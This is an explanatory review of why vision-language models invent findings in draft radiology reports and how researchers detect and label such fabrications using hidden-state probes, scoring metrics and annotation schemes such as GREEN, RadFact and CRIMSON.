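# Using internal features to detect fabricated findings in generated clinical reports

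## How models draft clinical reports and why they invent findings

A radiology report is what a radiologist writes after reading an X-ray or a scan. It usually has a findings section, which describes what the images show, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, can now draft these reports, most often for chest X-rays. The drafts are fluent, but parts of them are wrong. A model may write "there is a left pleural effusion" (fluid around the left lung) for a patient whose X-ray shows no fluid. Researchers usually check drafts by breaking them into single claims. A claim that the source image or record does not support is a fabricated finding. A radiologist who overlooks one may sign a report that sends a healthy patient for further tests. Some researchers try to flag these claims before a clinician reads the draft,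 using the numbers the model computes internally while it writes.

### Drafting systems in late 2026

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, July 2026) describes a model from the radiology AI company Harrison.ai that drafts reports on mammograms and on X-rays of the chest, limbs, abdomen, spine and pelvis. The model also takes earlier images and clinical history as input. The company trained it on about 6.5 million imaging studies. No jurisdiction has cleared it for clinical use. In a reader study cited in the technical report, the previous version of the model had a hallucination rate of 5.7%, compared with 19.3% for Microsoft's MAIRA-2 and 53.8% for the worst model tested.

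In late November the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given its drafting software Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. The software is still investigational, and only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorization, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). A successor model, Harrison.Rad 2, is available for research. Two competitors received the designation earlier in the year. Cognita Chest X-Ray was reportedly the first generative model in radiology to receive it, according to Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*. Aidoc's First Read followed in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

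Some related products are further along but do a different job. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a commercial tool that takes findings from whichever AI models a practice has chosen and fits them into the radiologist's own templates. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a product with full clearance to mark suspected abnormalities on the image. Rad AI projects that its reporting software will reach 20% of the US radiology market, or more than 80 million exams a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026), but the projection includes no figure for drafts written from images.

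### From X-ray to sentence

MAIRA-2 is a good worked example because Microsoft released the model, so outsiders can inspect every step. It consists of an image encoder, an adapter and a language decoder (Bannur, Bouzid et al., *MAIRA-2*, 2024).

The encoder receives a chest X-ray of 518 by 518 pixels and cuts it into 1,369 square patches (37 rows of 37), each 14 by 14 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes what the patch contains. The adapter, a small four-layer network, then converts these vectors into the format the decoder uses for text. The decoder is a language model, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the X-ray adds 1,369 tokens to its input. The text tokens come from the prompt, which includes the reason for the exam and the imaging technique. Where they exist, the prompt also includes a side view, the previous X-ray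 and the previous report.

The decoder has about seven billion parameters and writes one token at a time. Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *CWCD*, set out the general procedure for models of this type. Call the visual tokens *v*, the prompt *u* and the report so far *r*₁ to *r*ₜ₋₁. The decoder processes the whole sequence and produces a vector *h*ₜ for the current position. A final step turns *h*ₜ into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the report and repeats the procedure. The probability of a complete report is the product of these steps:

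P(*r* | *v*, *u*) = P(*r*₁ | *v*, *u*) × P(*r*₂ | *v*, *u*, *r*₁) × P(*r*₃ | *v*, *u*, *r*₁, *r*₂) × …

No step in this loop compares a finished sentence with the X-ray. The image, the prompt and the words the model has already written affect the next token only through the probabilities.

Much of the data for training and testing such models comes from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of de-identified chest X-rays paired with radiologists' free-text reports. Researchers can obtain it after credentialing and under a data-use agreement. They usually check a generated draft against the radiologist's report, which is called the reference report. MAIRA-2's developers used 158,555 training samples from 55,218 patients and 2,461 test samples from 285 patients. The test set averages more than eight studies per patient, and 89% of its samples have a prior study, compared with 64% in training. Its reports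 therefore contain many comparisons with earlier X-rays.

### Where invented findings come from

Some findings tend to appear together in reports. Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) are a typical pair, since both accompany heart failure. Srivastava and colleagues argue that once a draft mentions cardiomegaly, the word itself makes edema a likely continuation, even if the lungs in the image are clear. To support this, they measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Over 100 randomly chosen MIMIC-CXR images, LLaVA-Rad's attention shifted from the image tokens to the text as the report grew. This evidence is limited because attention weights sum to one, so a longer text will probably draw some weight away from the image in any case. The link between this shift and spurious pairs is also still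 a hypothesis.

*Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cheng and Subramanian tested the dependence more directly. They compared a model's output for real X-rays with its output for blank images, while varying how much of the preceding report the model received. The more preceding text it received, the smaller the advantage of the real image.

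How common a finding is also affects the errors models make. Across six models, *HalluCXR* (2026) found that the most often fabricated findings were lung opacity, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly, which are all common. The models tended to miss rare findings, including 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs). *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that a model called RadTex had higher precision on pathologies that were more frequent in training, meaning that a larger share of its statements about them were correct. The two results are compatible, because a model that writes "effusion" very often will produce many false effusions but will also be right fairly often, since effusions are common.

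References to earlier exams have a simpler explanation. Radiologists compare a new X-ray with the last one and write "unchanged" or "new from prior exam". If developers train a model on those reports but leave out the earlier images, the model learns to write these phrases without being able to make the comparison. Bannur and colleagues showed this by training a version of MAIRA-2 without prior studies. It mentioned comparisons at close to the dataset's background rate of about 75%. Similarly, a version trained without side views referred to them about as often as real reports do (36.1%). Training with side views cut the unfounded mentions to 5.1%.

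In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, used comparison language when the input contained no earlier exam. When trained on single images, it did so in 22.9% of findings sections and 43.8% of impressions. Training it with patient history, where available, reduced these rates to 10.7% and 25.8%, again on test cases without history. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because they counted any report containing one of 33 terms, and some of these, such as "increased" and "developing", can also describe a single image. Cleaning the training text works better on this one error. In the RadTex work, 43.0% of generated reports referred to prior exams. Deleting such sentences from the training reports removed 99.8% of these references but reduced clinical accuracy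 by 4.0%.

Models are more prone to all of these habits when the visual evidence is weak. Chest X-rays have low contrast, and many abnormalities are small or faint. Some models also make little use of the image they receive. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested medical question-answering models and found that 68–74% of responses contained claims about what the image showed. In 38–43% of responses, the model made such a claim but gave the same answer when the researchers changed the image. This shows that a model's confident description of an image does not always depend on the image, though models may behave differently when writing full reports.

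### Text copied from other patients' reports

Developers sometimes add retrieval, in which the system searches an archive for similar X-rays and adds their reports to the prompt. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects drafts. They took 100 MIMIC-CXR studies and an archive of 400 others, with no patients in common, and had LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose vision-language model, write three reports per study. It wrote one from the image alone, one from the image and the reports of the three most similar X-rays, and one from the image and deliberately mismatched reports. An automatic labeller marked which of fourteen conditions each text asserted. The researchers counted a finding as retrieval-induced if it appeared in the draft and in the retrieved reports but not in the reference report.

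| Input | Drafts with an unsupported finding | Drafts with a retrieval-induced finding | Clinical F1 (agreement with the reference, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 32% | 0% | 0.201 |
| Image and similar reports | 80% | 76% | 0.402 |
| Image and mismatched reports | 98% | 98% | 0.043 |

Retrieving similar reports doubled the drafts' accuracy score but also more than doubled the share of drafts with an unsupported finding. Judged by the score alone, retrieval would have seemed an improvement. Some overlap with the retrieved reports could arise by chance, so Idoko and colleagues also compared the image-only drafts with the reports that retrieval would have supplied for those studies. The overlap was 18%, far below the 76% with retrieval.

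Much of the effect was copying. When the prompt included similar reports, 95% of drafts contained a run of at least eight words that appeared verbatim in a retrieved report but not in the reference. The longest such run in each draft had a median length of 17 words. One copied phrase, "right breast is absent", described another patient's surgical history.

The retriever contributed to the problem because it matched images by anatomy and acquisition more than by disease. It returned at least one abnormal report for 24 of the 28 X-rays with no labelled pathology. Higher similarity did not protect against retrieval-induced findings, which occurred at rates of 80%, 80%, 60% and 84% from the least to the most similar quarter of cases. Filtering the reports by whether their conditions agreed with the patient's removed 61% of the unsupported material without losing useful content, but this filter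 used the true labels, which no system has when it drafts a report.

Idoko and colleagues attribute the invented findings to the retriever rather than the generator. That is hard to accept in full, because the generator repeated findings from the wrong reports in every draft in the mismatched condition. LLaVA-1.5 is also a weak radiology model that missed most true findings in all three conditions. A specialized model might rely less on borrowed text, so the percentages are best read as a demonstration of the mechanism.

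### What a detector can read

All of these causes affect the computation that produces the next token. A detector that uses this computation might pick up whether a word came from the image or from the surrounding text, which the finished sentence does not show.

The decoder processes tokens in stages called layers. Each layer takes one vector per token, mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes on an updated vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. MAIRA-2's decoder has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*). A detector could therefore use 131,072 numbers for each token in a draft.

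A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states from statements they have already labelled as fabricated or supported. It learns which patterns go with which label, then gives each new statement a score. A higher score means the statement is more suspect.

A dictionary feature is a direction in the space of hidden states, and its strength measures how active it is on a given token. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns these directions by rewriting each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features match concepts people recognize. For example, Bouzid and colleagues found one in MAIRA-2 that responds to descriptions of chest tube placement or removal.

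Steering means changing the hidden states during generation to change the text. Adding a multiple of a feature's direction should bring more of its concept into the draft, and subtracting it should reduce the concept's presence. In one example from MAIRA-2, strengthening a feature for descriptions without comparison removed every reference to a prior study.

These methods need white-box access, meaning access to hidden states or other internals. Gray-box detectors use only the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, and black-box detectors use only the written output. A hospital that buys a closed drafting product may receive only the text, in which case only the vendor can run a probe.

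### Scoring a detector

Research in this area often uses AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fabricated statement higher than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing yields an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking yields 1.

Suppose a draft has six statements. Two are fabricated, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and four are supported, with scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are eight ways to pair a fabricated statement with a supported one. The fabricated statement scores higher in every pair except one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

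AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, evaluates the flags a clinician would see. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are fabricated, and recall is the share of fabricated statements that the detector flags. A common way to compute the area is to rank the statements from highest to lowest score and average the precision at each fabricated one. The first statement on the list is fabricated, so precision there is 1. The second fabricated statement is third, where precision is 2/3, so the average is 0.83. Guessing would give about 0.33, the share of fabricated statements in the draft.

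Fabrications become rarer if we keep the two fabricated statements and replace each supported one with ten that have the same score. The AUROC is still 0.875 because the proportion of correctly ranked pairs has not changed. But ten supported statements now rank between the two fabricated ones, so precision at the second falls to 2/12 and the AUPRC drops to 0.58, compared with about 0.05 for guessing. A radiologist would have to review ten false alarms to catch both fabrications.

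## Deciding what counts as a fabricated finding

Researchers need a label for every statement to compute an AUROC, but they disagree on how to assign these labels. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* notes that no definition of hallucination is universally accepted and that some definitions contradict each other. It distinguishes factual hallucinations, which contradict verifiable knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input. Fabricated findings are faithfulness hallucinations, because they can be medically plausible but wrong for the patient.

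An invented case shows how much room this leaves. A patient has a chest X-ray after a fall and has never had one before. The radiologist reports a small right pleural effusion, a small left pneumothorax, a fractured left rib and mild cardiomegaly, and rules out consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). A model drafts six statements about the same X-ray:

1. There is a small left pleural effusion.
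2. There is no pneumothorax.
3. There is moderate cardiomegaly.
4. The heart size is unchanged from the prior exam.
5. There is consolidation in the right lower lobe.
6. There are degenerative changes in the thoracic spine.

The changes in the spine are real and visible, but the radiologist did not think them worth mentioning. The draft leaves out the broken rib. The number of fabricated statements ranges from one to six, depending on the definition of fabrication.

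### Six types of error

Several later schemes build on the six error categories in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023). Six board-certified radiologists compared 200 candidate reports, four for each of 50 MIMIC-CXR studies, with the reference reports. They counted the errors in each category, separating clinically significant errors from insignificant ones.

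Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, took over these categories almost word for word as instructions for a language model:

- **False finding:** the candidate reports a finding that the reference does not contain.
- **Missing finding:** the candidate leaves out a finding that the reference contains.
- **Wrong location:** the finding is real, but the candidate puts it in the wrong place.
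- **Wrong severity:** the finding is real, but the candidate makes it milder or worse than it is.
- **False comparison:** the candidate mentions a comparison that is not in the reference.
- **Missing comparison:** the candidate leaves out a change from an earlier study.

GREEN is a smaller model trained on GPT-4's results from applying the list to 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports. It also converts the counts into a score. The model's instructions include an odd line, "evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports", which, taken literally, would exclude both false findings and missing findings.

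The original list did not come from studying what models invent. Yu and colleagues' candidates were real reports on other patients, retrieved because their text scored well against the reference on one of four automatic metrics, so the errors are differences between two radiologists' reports on two different people. *FineRadScore* (2024) nevertheless describes the candidates as AI-generated. *RadRef* (2026) points out that they are real reports, and for that reason adds 500 studies with drafts from MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad. The categories still make sense for model output, but the ReXVal counts cannot show how often a model makes each type of error. *ReEvalMed* (2025) also points out that the radiologists did not record why they considered an error significant.

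The six radiologists also disagreed about the number of errors. Ostmeier and colleagues calculated that any two of them differed by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report. Individual radiologists strayed furthest from the group average on false findings, by 0.28 to 0.67 errors per report, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 for wrong locations. GREEN's accuracy against the average radiologist was also lower for false findings (34%) than for wrong locations (60%). Part of the gap may be because false findings are more common, which leaves more to disagree about. Even so, expert counts are noisy for false findings, the category that matters most for a fabrication detector.

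### Eight categories, and what the totals hide

The *HalluCXR* benchmark uses a longer list and assigns each error a severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (clinically dangerous). It tested six models on 856 chest X-rays, with three prompts per image that asked for a description of all findings, a yes-or-no answer about one finding, and a differential diagnosis (a list of possible explanations). The 15,408 outputs contained 44,888 errors.

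| Category | Meaning | Severity | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Finding is not present | 1–3 | 50.3% |
| Omission | Real finding is missing | 1–3 | 30.2% |
| Reasoning error | Wrong clinical inference | 2–3 | 6.5% |
| Severity distortion | Finding is overstated or understated | 1–2 | 4.2% |
| Detail fabrication | Invented specifics | 1–3 | 2.9% |
| Spatial error | Wrong side or location | 2–3 | 2.9% |
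| Template overfitting | Generic stock text | 1–2 | 2.7% |
| Self-contradiction | Conflicting statements | 1–2 | 0.3% |

The shares for the last six categories are slightly too low because the researchers counted only fabrications and omissions for one of the models, GPT-5.1.

Between 61.9% and 82.3% of outputs contained at least one error, depending on the model, but these rates include omissions as well as fabrications. The 153 X-rays with none of the benchmark's 12 findings give a cleaner measure because there are no findings to omit. On those, the error rate ranged from 7.6% for BiomedCLIP, which only matches images to a fixed list of findings, to 89.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. One in three prompts asked for a differential diagnosis, which encourages speculation even about a healthy chest, so a model that only drafts reports might fabricate less often.

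Leaving out omissions also changes which model looks worst. Qwen2-VL had the highest error rate overall, but its rate on the normal X-rays, 43.4%, was the second lowest, probably because it tended to deny findings. When the researchers asked it about individual findings, it confirmed only 20.8% of those that were present. Gemini 3 Flash tended to do the opposite, with 6,143 fabrications and 1,061 omissions.

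Two of the researchers, both trained in clinical informatics, annotated 250 outputs to check the automatic methods. A keyword search that compared each output with the 12 labels agreed well with their annotations, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.959 and a Cohen's kappa (which measures agreement beyond chance) of 0.870. But the search ignores left and right, so it would not flag the effusion on the wrong side in the sample draft.

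A language model assigned the finer categories and the severities, and there is weaker evidence that these labels are accurate. The model flagged errors in 34 of the 38 outputs that the annotators considered error-free. In a sample of 175 outputs, its error categories overlapped with theirs in 91.2%, and its severity ratings were within one point of theirs in 97.1%. But the severity scale has only three points, so two ratings fail that test only when one is a 1 and the other is a 3. The benchmark's figure for outputs with a severe error, 36.4% to 80.2% depending on the model tested, rests largely on these ratings and is less trustworthy than the keyword results.

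### Statements that the image can settle

*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower definition. A visually irrelevant hallucination is clinical content that the model explicitly wrote, that a reader can assess from the image alone, and that the image does not support. The name is a little misleading, since the definition includes statements that the image directly contradicts. It covers positive statements, negative statements and descriptions of normal anatomy, but not omissions.

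To test detectors against this definition, Zou and colleagues took 100 supported statements and made one small change to each. They swapped left and right, reversed a negation, altered the severity or substituted a different finding. Two clinicians then reviewed all 200 statements. The two statements in each pair differ so little that a detector cannot rely on unusual wording.

Excluding content that the image cannot settle leaves out some common fabrications. Generated reports often invent the phrase "unchanged from the prior exam," and a single X-ray cannot show whether anything has changed. A detector built for this definition could ignore such phrases without lowering its score, even though checking the patient's record would expose them immediately.

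The researchers also applied the definition imperfectly. For reports that models wrote on their own, two language models compared the text with the reference answer, and the researchers kept the labels on which both agreed. Under this procedure, the degenerative spine in the sample draft would probably count as a hallucination, although it is visible on the X-ray. More generally, *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) explains that when a language model turns reports into labels, a mismatch can come from the radiologist's report, the drafting model or the labeller, and an "incorrect" label alone does not show which.

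### Omissions and false denials

Zou and colleagues also exclude omitted findings, which a detector that scores written statements cannot score. The fractured rib in the sample case has no tokens in the draft, and so no hidden states of its own for a probe to classify. Even a perfect detector would pass a draft that read only "single frontal view of the chest", whatever the X-ray showed, so someone still has to check the image for findings the draft left out.

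"There is no pneumothorax" is different. The patient has one, so the draft has missed it, but it has done so in writing. Schemes handle this kind of false denial in different ways:

- GREEN has no type for it. The closest match is a missing finding.
- Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, discard all normal findings before comparing two reports, because radiologists differ in how many they write down. The denial disappears, and only the missing pneumothorax counts.
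- Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, match the denial with the pneumothorax in the reference and count one error of status, rather than an omission plus an invention.
- *ReXErr-V1*, a dataset of reports with deliberately inserted errors, lists "False Prediction" and "False Negation" as separate types.

*HalluCXR* appears to count false denials as omissions, because its keyword search looks for findings that the output affirms. Some of the 30.2% of errors in that category are therefore statements a detector could catch, but the benchmark does not break the category down.

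A false denial is an error but not an invented disease, and the risks differ. A fabricated pneumothorax could lead to an unnecessary chest tube, while a false denial could leave a collapsed lung untreated. The causes may differ too. A model can write "no pneumothorax" simply because it is a stock phrase, so a probe that recognizes invented disease will not necessarily recognize a false denial. A tool for clinicians should probably flag both, but a single pooled score would not show how well the detector catches each type of error.

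### Grading severity

Some fabrications hardly matter. Hardy, Kim and Rajpurkar (2024), in *ReXTrust*, which presents a detector that reads hidden states, contrast an invented "single portable view of the chest" with an invented pneumothorax. They had GPT-4o sort statements into four tiers:

1. Findings that need emergency treatment, such as a tension pneumothorax or a misplaced breathing tube.
2. Findings that need action but not urgently, such as a thyroid nodule.
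3. Findings with no clinical significance, such as a harmless anatomical variation.
4. Anything else.

The researchers treat the top two tiers as clinically significant. GPT-4o graded each negative statement by its opposite, so "there is no pneumothorax" belongs in the emergency tier. This is sensible because falsely denying an emergency is dangerous. However, the top tiers can then include routine normal statements, so a detector's results on "clinically significant" statements cover more than invented disease.

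An expert clinician checked 60 of these grades, 15 from each tier. The clinician moved 8 of the 30 statements in the two lower tiers up into the top two, and moved none of the 30 in the top tiers down. GPT-4o's mistakes were all grades that were too low, so the group it marked as significant probably contains few wrong entries but misses some significant statements. The sample is small, so 8 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 44%, and none out of 30 with a rate of up to 11%.

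Corbière and colleagues found a mismatch in the opposite direction. They had a language model write three versions of each of 100 CT reports and insert up to seven errors per version, all intended to be clinically significant. Radiologists who compared the versions with the originals logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29% as significant. A language model's judgments of clinical significance can evidently be too strict or too lenient, depending on the task.

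Severity also depends on the patient. Baharoon and colleagues give the example of calcification in the aorta, which is expected at 75 but may need follow-up at 25. Their scheme accounts for age and the reason for the exam. Hardy and colleagues' prompt contains only the statement, so GPT-4o would receive the same input for identical sentences about these two patients.

### The sample draft under four schemes

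The table applies four sets of definitions to the invented draft. Hardy and colleagues count a statement as hallucinated if the reference supports it only partly or not at all, so moderate cardiomegaly counts even though the heart is enlarged. The severity grades are judgment calls, and another reader might move some by a level.

| Draft statement | Ostmeier and colleagues | *HalluCXR* | Zou and colleagues | Hardy and colleagues |
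|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small left effusion (it is on the right) | Wrong location | Spatial error, severity 2 | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, tier 2 |
| No pneumothorax (there is one) | Missing finding | Omission, severity 3 | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, tier 1 |
| Moderate cardiomegaly (it is mild) | Wrong severity | Severity distortion, severity 1 | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, tier 2 |
| Heart unchanged from prior exam (there was none) | False comparison | Detail fabrication, severity 1 | Excluded | Hallucinated, tier 3 |
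| Right lower lobe consolidation (there is none) | False finding | Fabrication, severity 3 | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, tier 2 |
| Degenerative spine (visible, but not in the reference) | False finding | Fabrication, severity 1 | Supported | Hallucinated, tier 3 |
| *Rib fracture, which the draft never mentions* | Missing finding | Omission, severity 3 | Excluded | No statement to score |

Suppose a detector flags the left effusion and the consolidation and passes everything else. If the target is disease that the X-ray does not show on either side, only the consolidation qualifies, so recall is 100% and precision is 50%. Under Zou and colleagues' definition, both flags are correct but the detector misses two hallucinations, so precision is 100% and recall is 50%. Under Hardy and colleagues' labels, precision is again 100%, but recall falls to 33% because the detector misses four statements,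 including the one about the spine, which is true.

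## Labelling statements as supported or unsupported

Researchers need labelled statements to train a probe and more to test it. Radiologists could check each statement against the X-ray, but this is slow and expensive. Hardy and colleagues trained and tested their detector on drafts for 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies, each containing several statements. They had a language model compare these statements with radiologists' reference reports. A "fabricated" label therefore means that the language model did not find the statement in the reference report, though the X-ray may still show the finding.

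### From a draft to yes-or-no labels

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) introduced this labelling method for a black-box detector and applied it to whole sentences. Hardy and colleagues adopted the method but first split sentences that make several claims. For example, they split "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" into three statements. Without the split, if the patient has an effusion, the whole sentence is labelled "fabricated", even though the other two claims may be true. After splitting, only the claim about the effusion gets that label.

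Even after splitting, it can be unclear what to count as one finding. One report may describe "moderate bilateral pleural effusions" and another a small right effusion and a moderate left one. RadMatch, the method of Corbière and colleagues, therefore lets several findings in one report match a single finding in the other.

The next step is to test for entailment, meaning whether the reference report implies the statement. GPT-4 (in Zhang's work) or GPT-4o (in Hardy's) chooses one of three answers:

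- **Completely entailed:** the reference confirms the statement. A normal or negative statement also qualifies if the reference does not contradict it, because radiologists do not list everything that is normal.
- **Partially entailed:** the statement is close but differs in a detail such as severity or location, or a mention of an earlier exam makes the comparison unclear.
- **Not entailed:** the reference contradicts the statement, or the statement asserts an abnormality that the reference does not mention.

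Both groups then reduce the three answers to two labels by counting partially entailed statements as fabricated. Suppose the reference report reads "Small right pleural effusion. Bilateral atelectasis. Heart size is unchanged." (Atelectasis is a partial collapse of lung tissue.) A draft with five statements would get these labels:

| Draft statement | Entailment | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | Complete (the reference does not mention one) | Supported |
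| No pleural effusion | None (contradicted) | Fabricated |
| Atelectasis in the left lung | Complete (included in "bilateral") | Supported |
| Heart size is normal | Partial ("unchanged" does not settle it) | Fabricated |
| Healed rib fracture | None (the reference does not mention one) | Fabricated |

The heart may well be normal, and the X-ray may show an old fracture that the radiologist did not think worth reporting. The denial of a pneumothorax is accepted without confirmation, but the rib fracture is not. Corbière and colleagues also assume that a reference report lists every abnormality. This assumption is reasonable for a pneumothorax, which a radiologist would rarely leave out, but weaker for minor findings.

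Zhang's group treats partial entailment differently in its detector than in its labels. The detector checks each sentence against other drafts that the model wrote for the same X-ray, and it counts a partial match as support. The group reasons that models often get small details wrong in these extra drafts. A sentence with the wrong severity can therefore pass the detector's check but still be labelled "fabricated", which lowers the detector's measured performance.

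### Metrics that score whole reports

Other tools score the report as a whole. Researchers mostly use these scores to compare drafting models, but some also turn them into labels.

CheXbert is a labeller that maps a report to 14 common chest X-ray categories. The usual score is F1 over the categories marked present in the draft and the reference, which cannot detect a fabricated finding outside those categories. RadGraph extracts anatomical terms, observations and the relations between them, and a second F1 score measures how much these overlap between the draft and the reference. Zhang and colleagues consider RadGraph precision, the share of extracted terms in the draft that also appear in the reference, the most direct proxy for fabrication among the automatic scores they used. Corbière and colleagues point out that both tools handle negation and uncertainty poorly and do not account for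 how much an error matters.

RadFact, which Bannur and colleagues introduced with MAIRA-2, is closer to the labelling method above. A language model splits the draft and reference reports into phrases with one finding each, then checks whether the other report entails each phrase. Fabrication lowers the share of draft phrases that the reference entails, and omission lowers the share of reference phrases that the draft entails. MAIRA-2 can also draw a box around a finding on the X-ray, and RadFact scores whether the box fits the statement. This can catch a correct sentence whose box is in the wrong place, but it requires reference boxes, which ordinary reports do not have.

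GREEN combines fabrication and omission in one number. Ostmeier and colleagues define it as

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

and set it to 0 if no findings match. The errors are the significant ones from all six categories, with equal weight. Insignificant errors do not affect the score.

Because a missing finding costs as much as a false one, a draft can improve its score while inventing more. Suppose the reference report has five findings and all errors are significant:

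| Draft | Matched | Missing | False | GREEN | Share of draft findings that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

Draft B recovers one missing finding and adds a false one. Its GREEN score rises from 0.50 to 0.57, although it has twice as many false findings as draft A. Draft C has three times as many false findings as draft A and the same score. The last column, which is essentially what RadFact measures in one direction, falls each time. A higher GREEN score therefore does not show that a model fabricates less. This matters for work such as *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026), which steers radiology models and reports its main gains in GREEN and other overall scores.

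In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026) asked five vision-language models 4,392 questions about endoscopy images and labelled an answer as hallucinated if its GREEN score was below 1. By this rule, between 44.1% and 76.5% of answers were hallucinated, depending on the model.

Under this formula, some labels have little to do with fabrication. An answer that leaves out a significant finding scores below 1 and counts as hallucinated even if it invents nothing, while an answer with an invented but insignificant detail can score 1 and pass. Omissions are probably less of a problem in this benchmark because its answers are often very short. For example, "colon" for an image of the cecum (the first part of the large intestine) is wrong rather than incomplete. The rule would be less suitable for full reports, where omissions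 are common, and it would not identify which sentence was at fault.

### How well the metrics agree with radiologists

Most tests of agreement use Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. On the 200 ReXVal reports, Ostmeier and colleagues found a tau of 0.63 between GREEN and the radiologists' error counts. BLEU, which measures word overlap, reached 0.35. RadGraph reached 0.57 in their table but 0.47 in their text. A simple count of the errors GREEN found reached 0.79, which was higher than the GREEN score itself and close to the agreement among the radiologists (0.81).

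These figures are probably too favorable. *RadRef* reports that the ReXVal radiologists' error counts have a tau of 0.55 with report length alone, so a metric can score well partly by tracking report length. When *RadRef* compared only reports on the same X-ray and counted only false and missing findings, CRIMSON had the highest tau at 0.48, followed by GREEN (0.40), RadFact (0.36), RadGraph (0.28) and CheXbert (0.15).

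The table below shows results for false findings alone. The first two columns of numbers, from *RadRef*, give the share of report pairs in which the metric ranked the report with fewer false findings higher, so guessing would give 50%. The last column, from *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), shows how strongly each metric correlated with two radiologists' judgments. The radiologists looked at the X-rays and judged whether 970 drafts from MedGemma-27B were clinically acceptable.

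| Metric | False findings, ReXVal | False findings, model drafts (radiologist 1 / 2) | Correlation with acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 56.2% | 48.5% / 60.8% | −0.13 |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 42.9% / 57.7% | 0.37 |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 51.6% / 58.7% | 0.70 |
| RadFact | 76.9% | 57.6% / 58.0% | Not tested |
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 75.8% / 76.0% | Not tested |
| The other radiologist | Not tested | 71.0% / 57.5% | Not tested |

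On drafts written by models, rather than real reports like those in ReXVal, CRIMSON was the only metric in the table that did significantly better than guessing. The other metrics did poorly partly because the radiologists often disagreed with each other. These metrics also score the whole report, including its omissions, so a poor result does not prove that a language model labels single statements equally badly.

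Kontogeorgis and colleagues averaged the results over the ten drafts for each X-ray before computing GREEN's correlation of 0.70. The correlation therefore shows that GREEN can help identify X-rays the model handles badly, but not that it can help identify the bad draft among the ten. CheXbert's slightly negative correlation is compatible with no relationship.

Corbière and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on individual decisions. Three radiologists reviewed 1,091 decisions that RadMatch made on 60 studies. The drafts came from 13 models and six standard normal templates. The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors, but they could see each decision before judging it, which makes agreement more likely. They checked whether RadMatch had compared two texts correctly, not whether the reference report was right about the patient.

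The choice of language model seems to matter little above a certain size. Corbière's group ran RadMatch with eight models, and seven gave similar results on most test sets. The exception was MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model that often produced invalid matches.

### Where labels go wrong

Even a perfect text comparison can mislabel statements if the reference report contains mistakes. If the original report missed a finding that the draft correctly mentions, the draft's statement is labelled "fabricated". Kontogeorgis and colleagues had their radiologists judge the original reports by the same rules as the drafts, and 30 of the 97 were unacceptable because a clinically relevant finding was wrong or missing. That count combines wrong and missing findings, so it doesn't show how often correct statements are labelled "fabricated".

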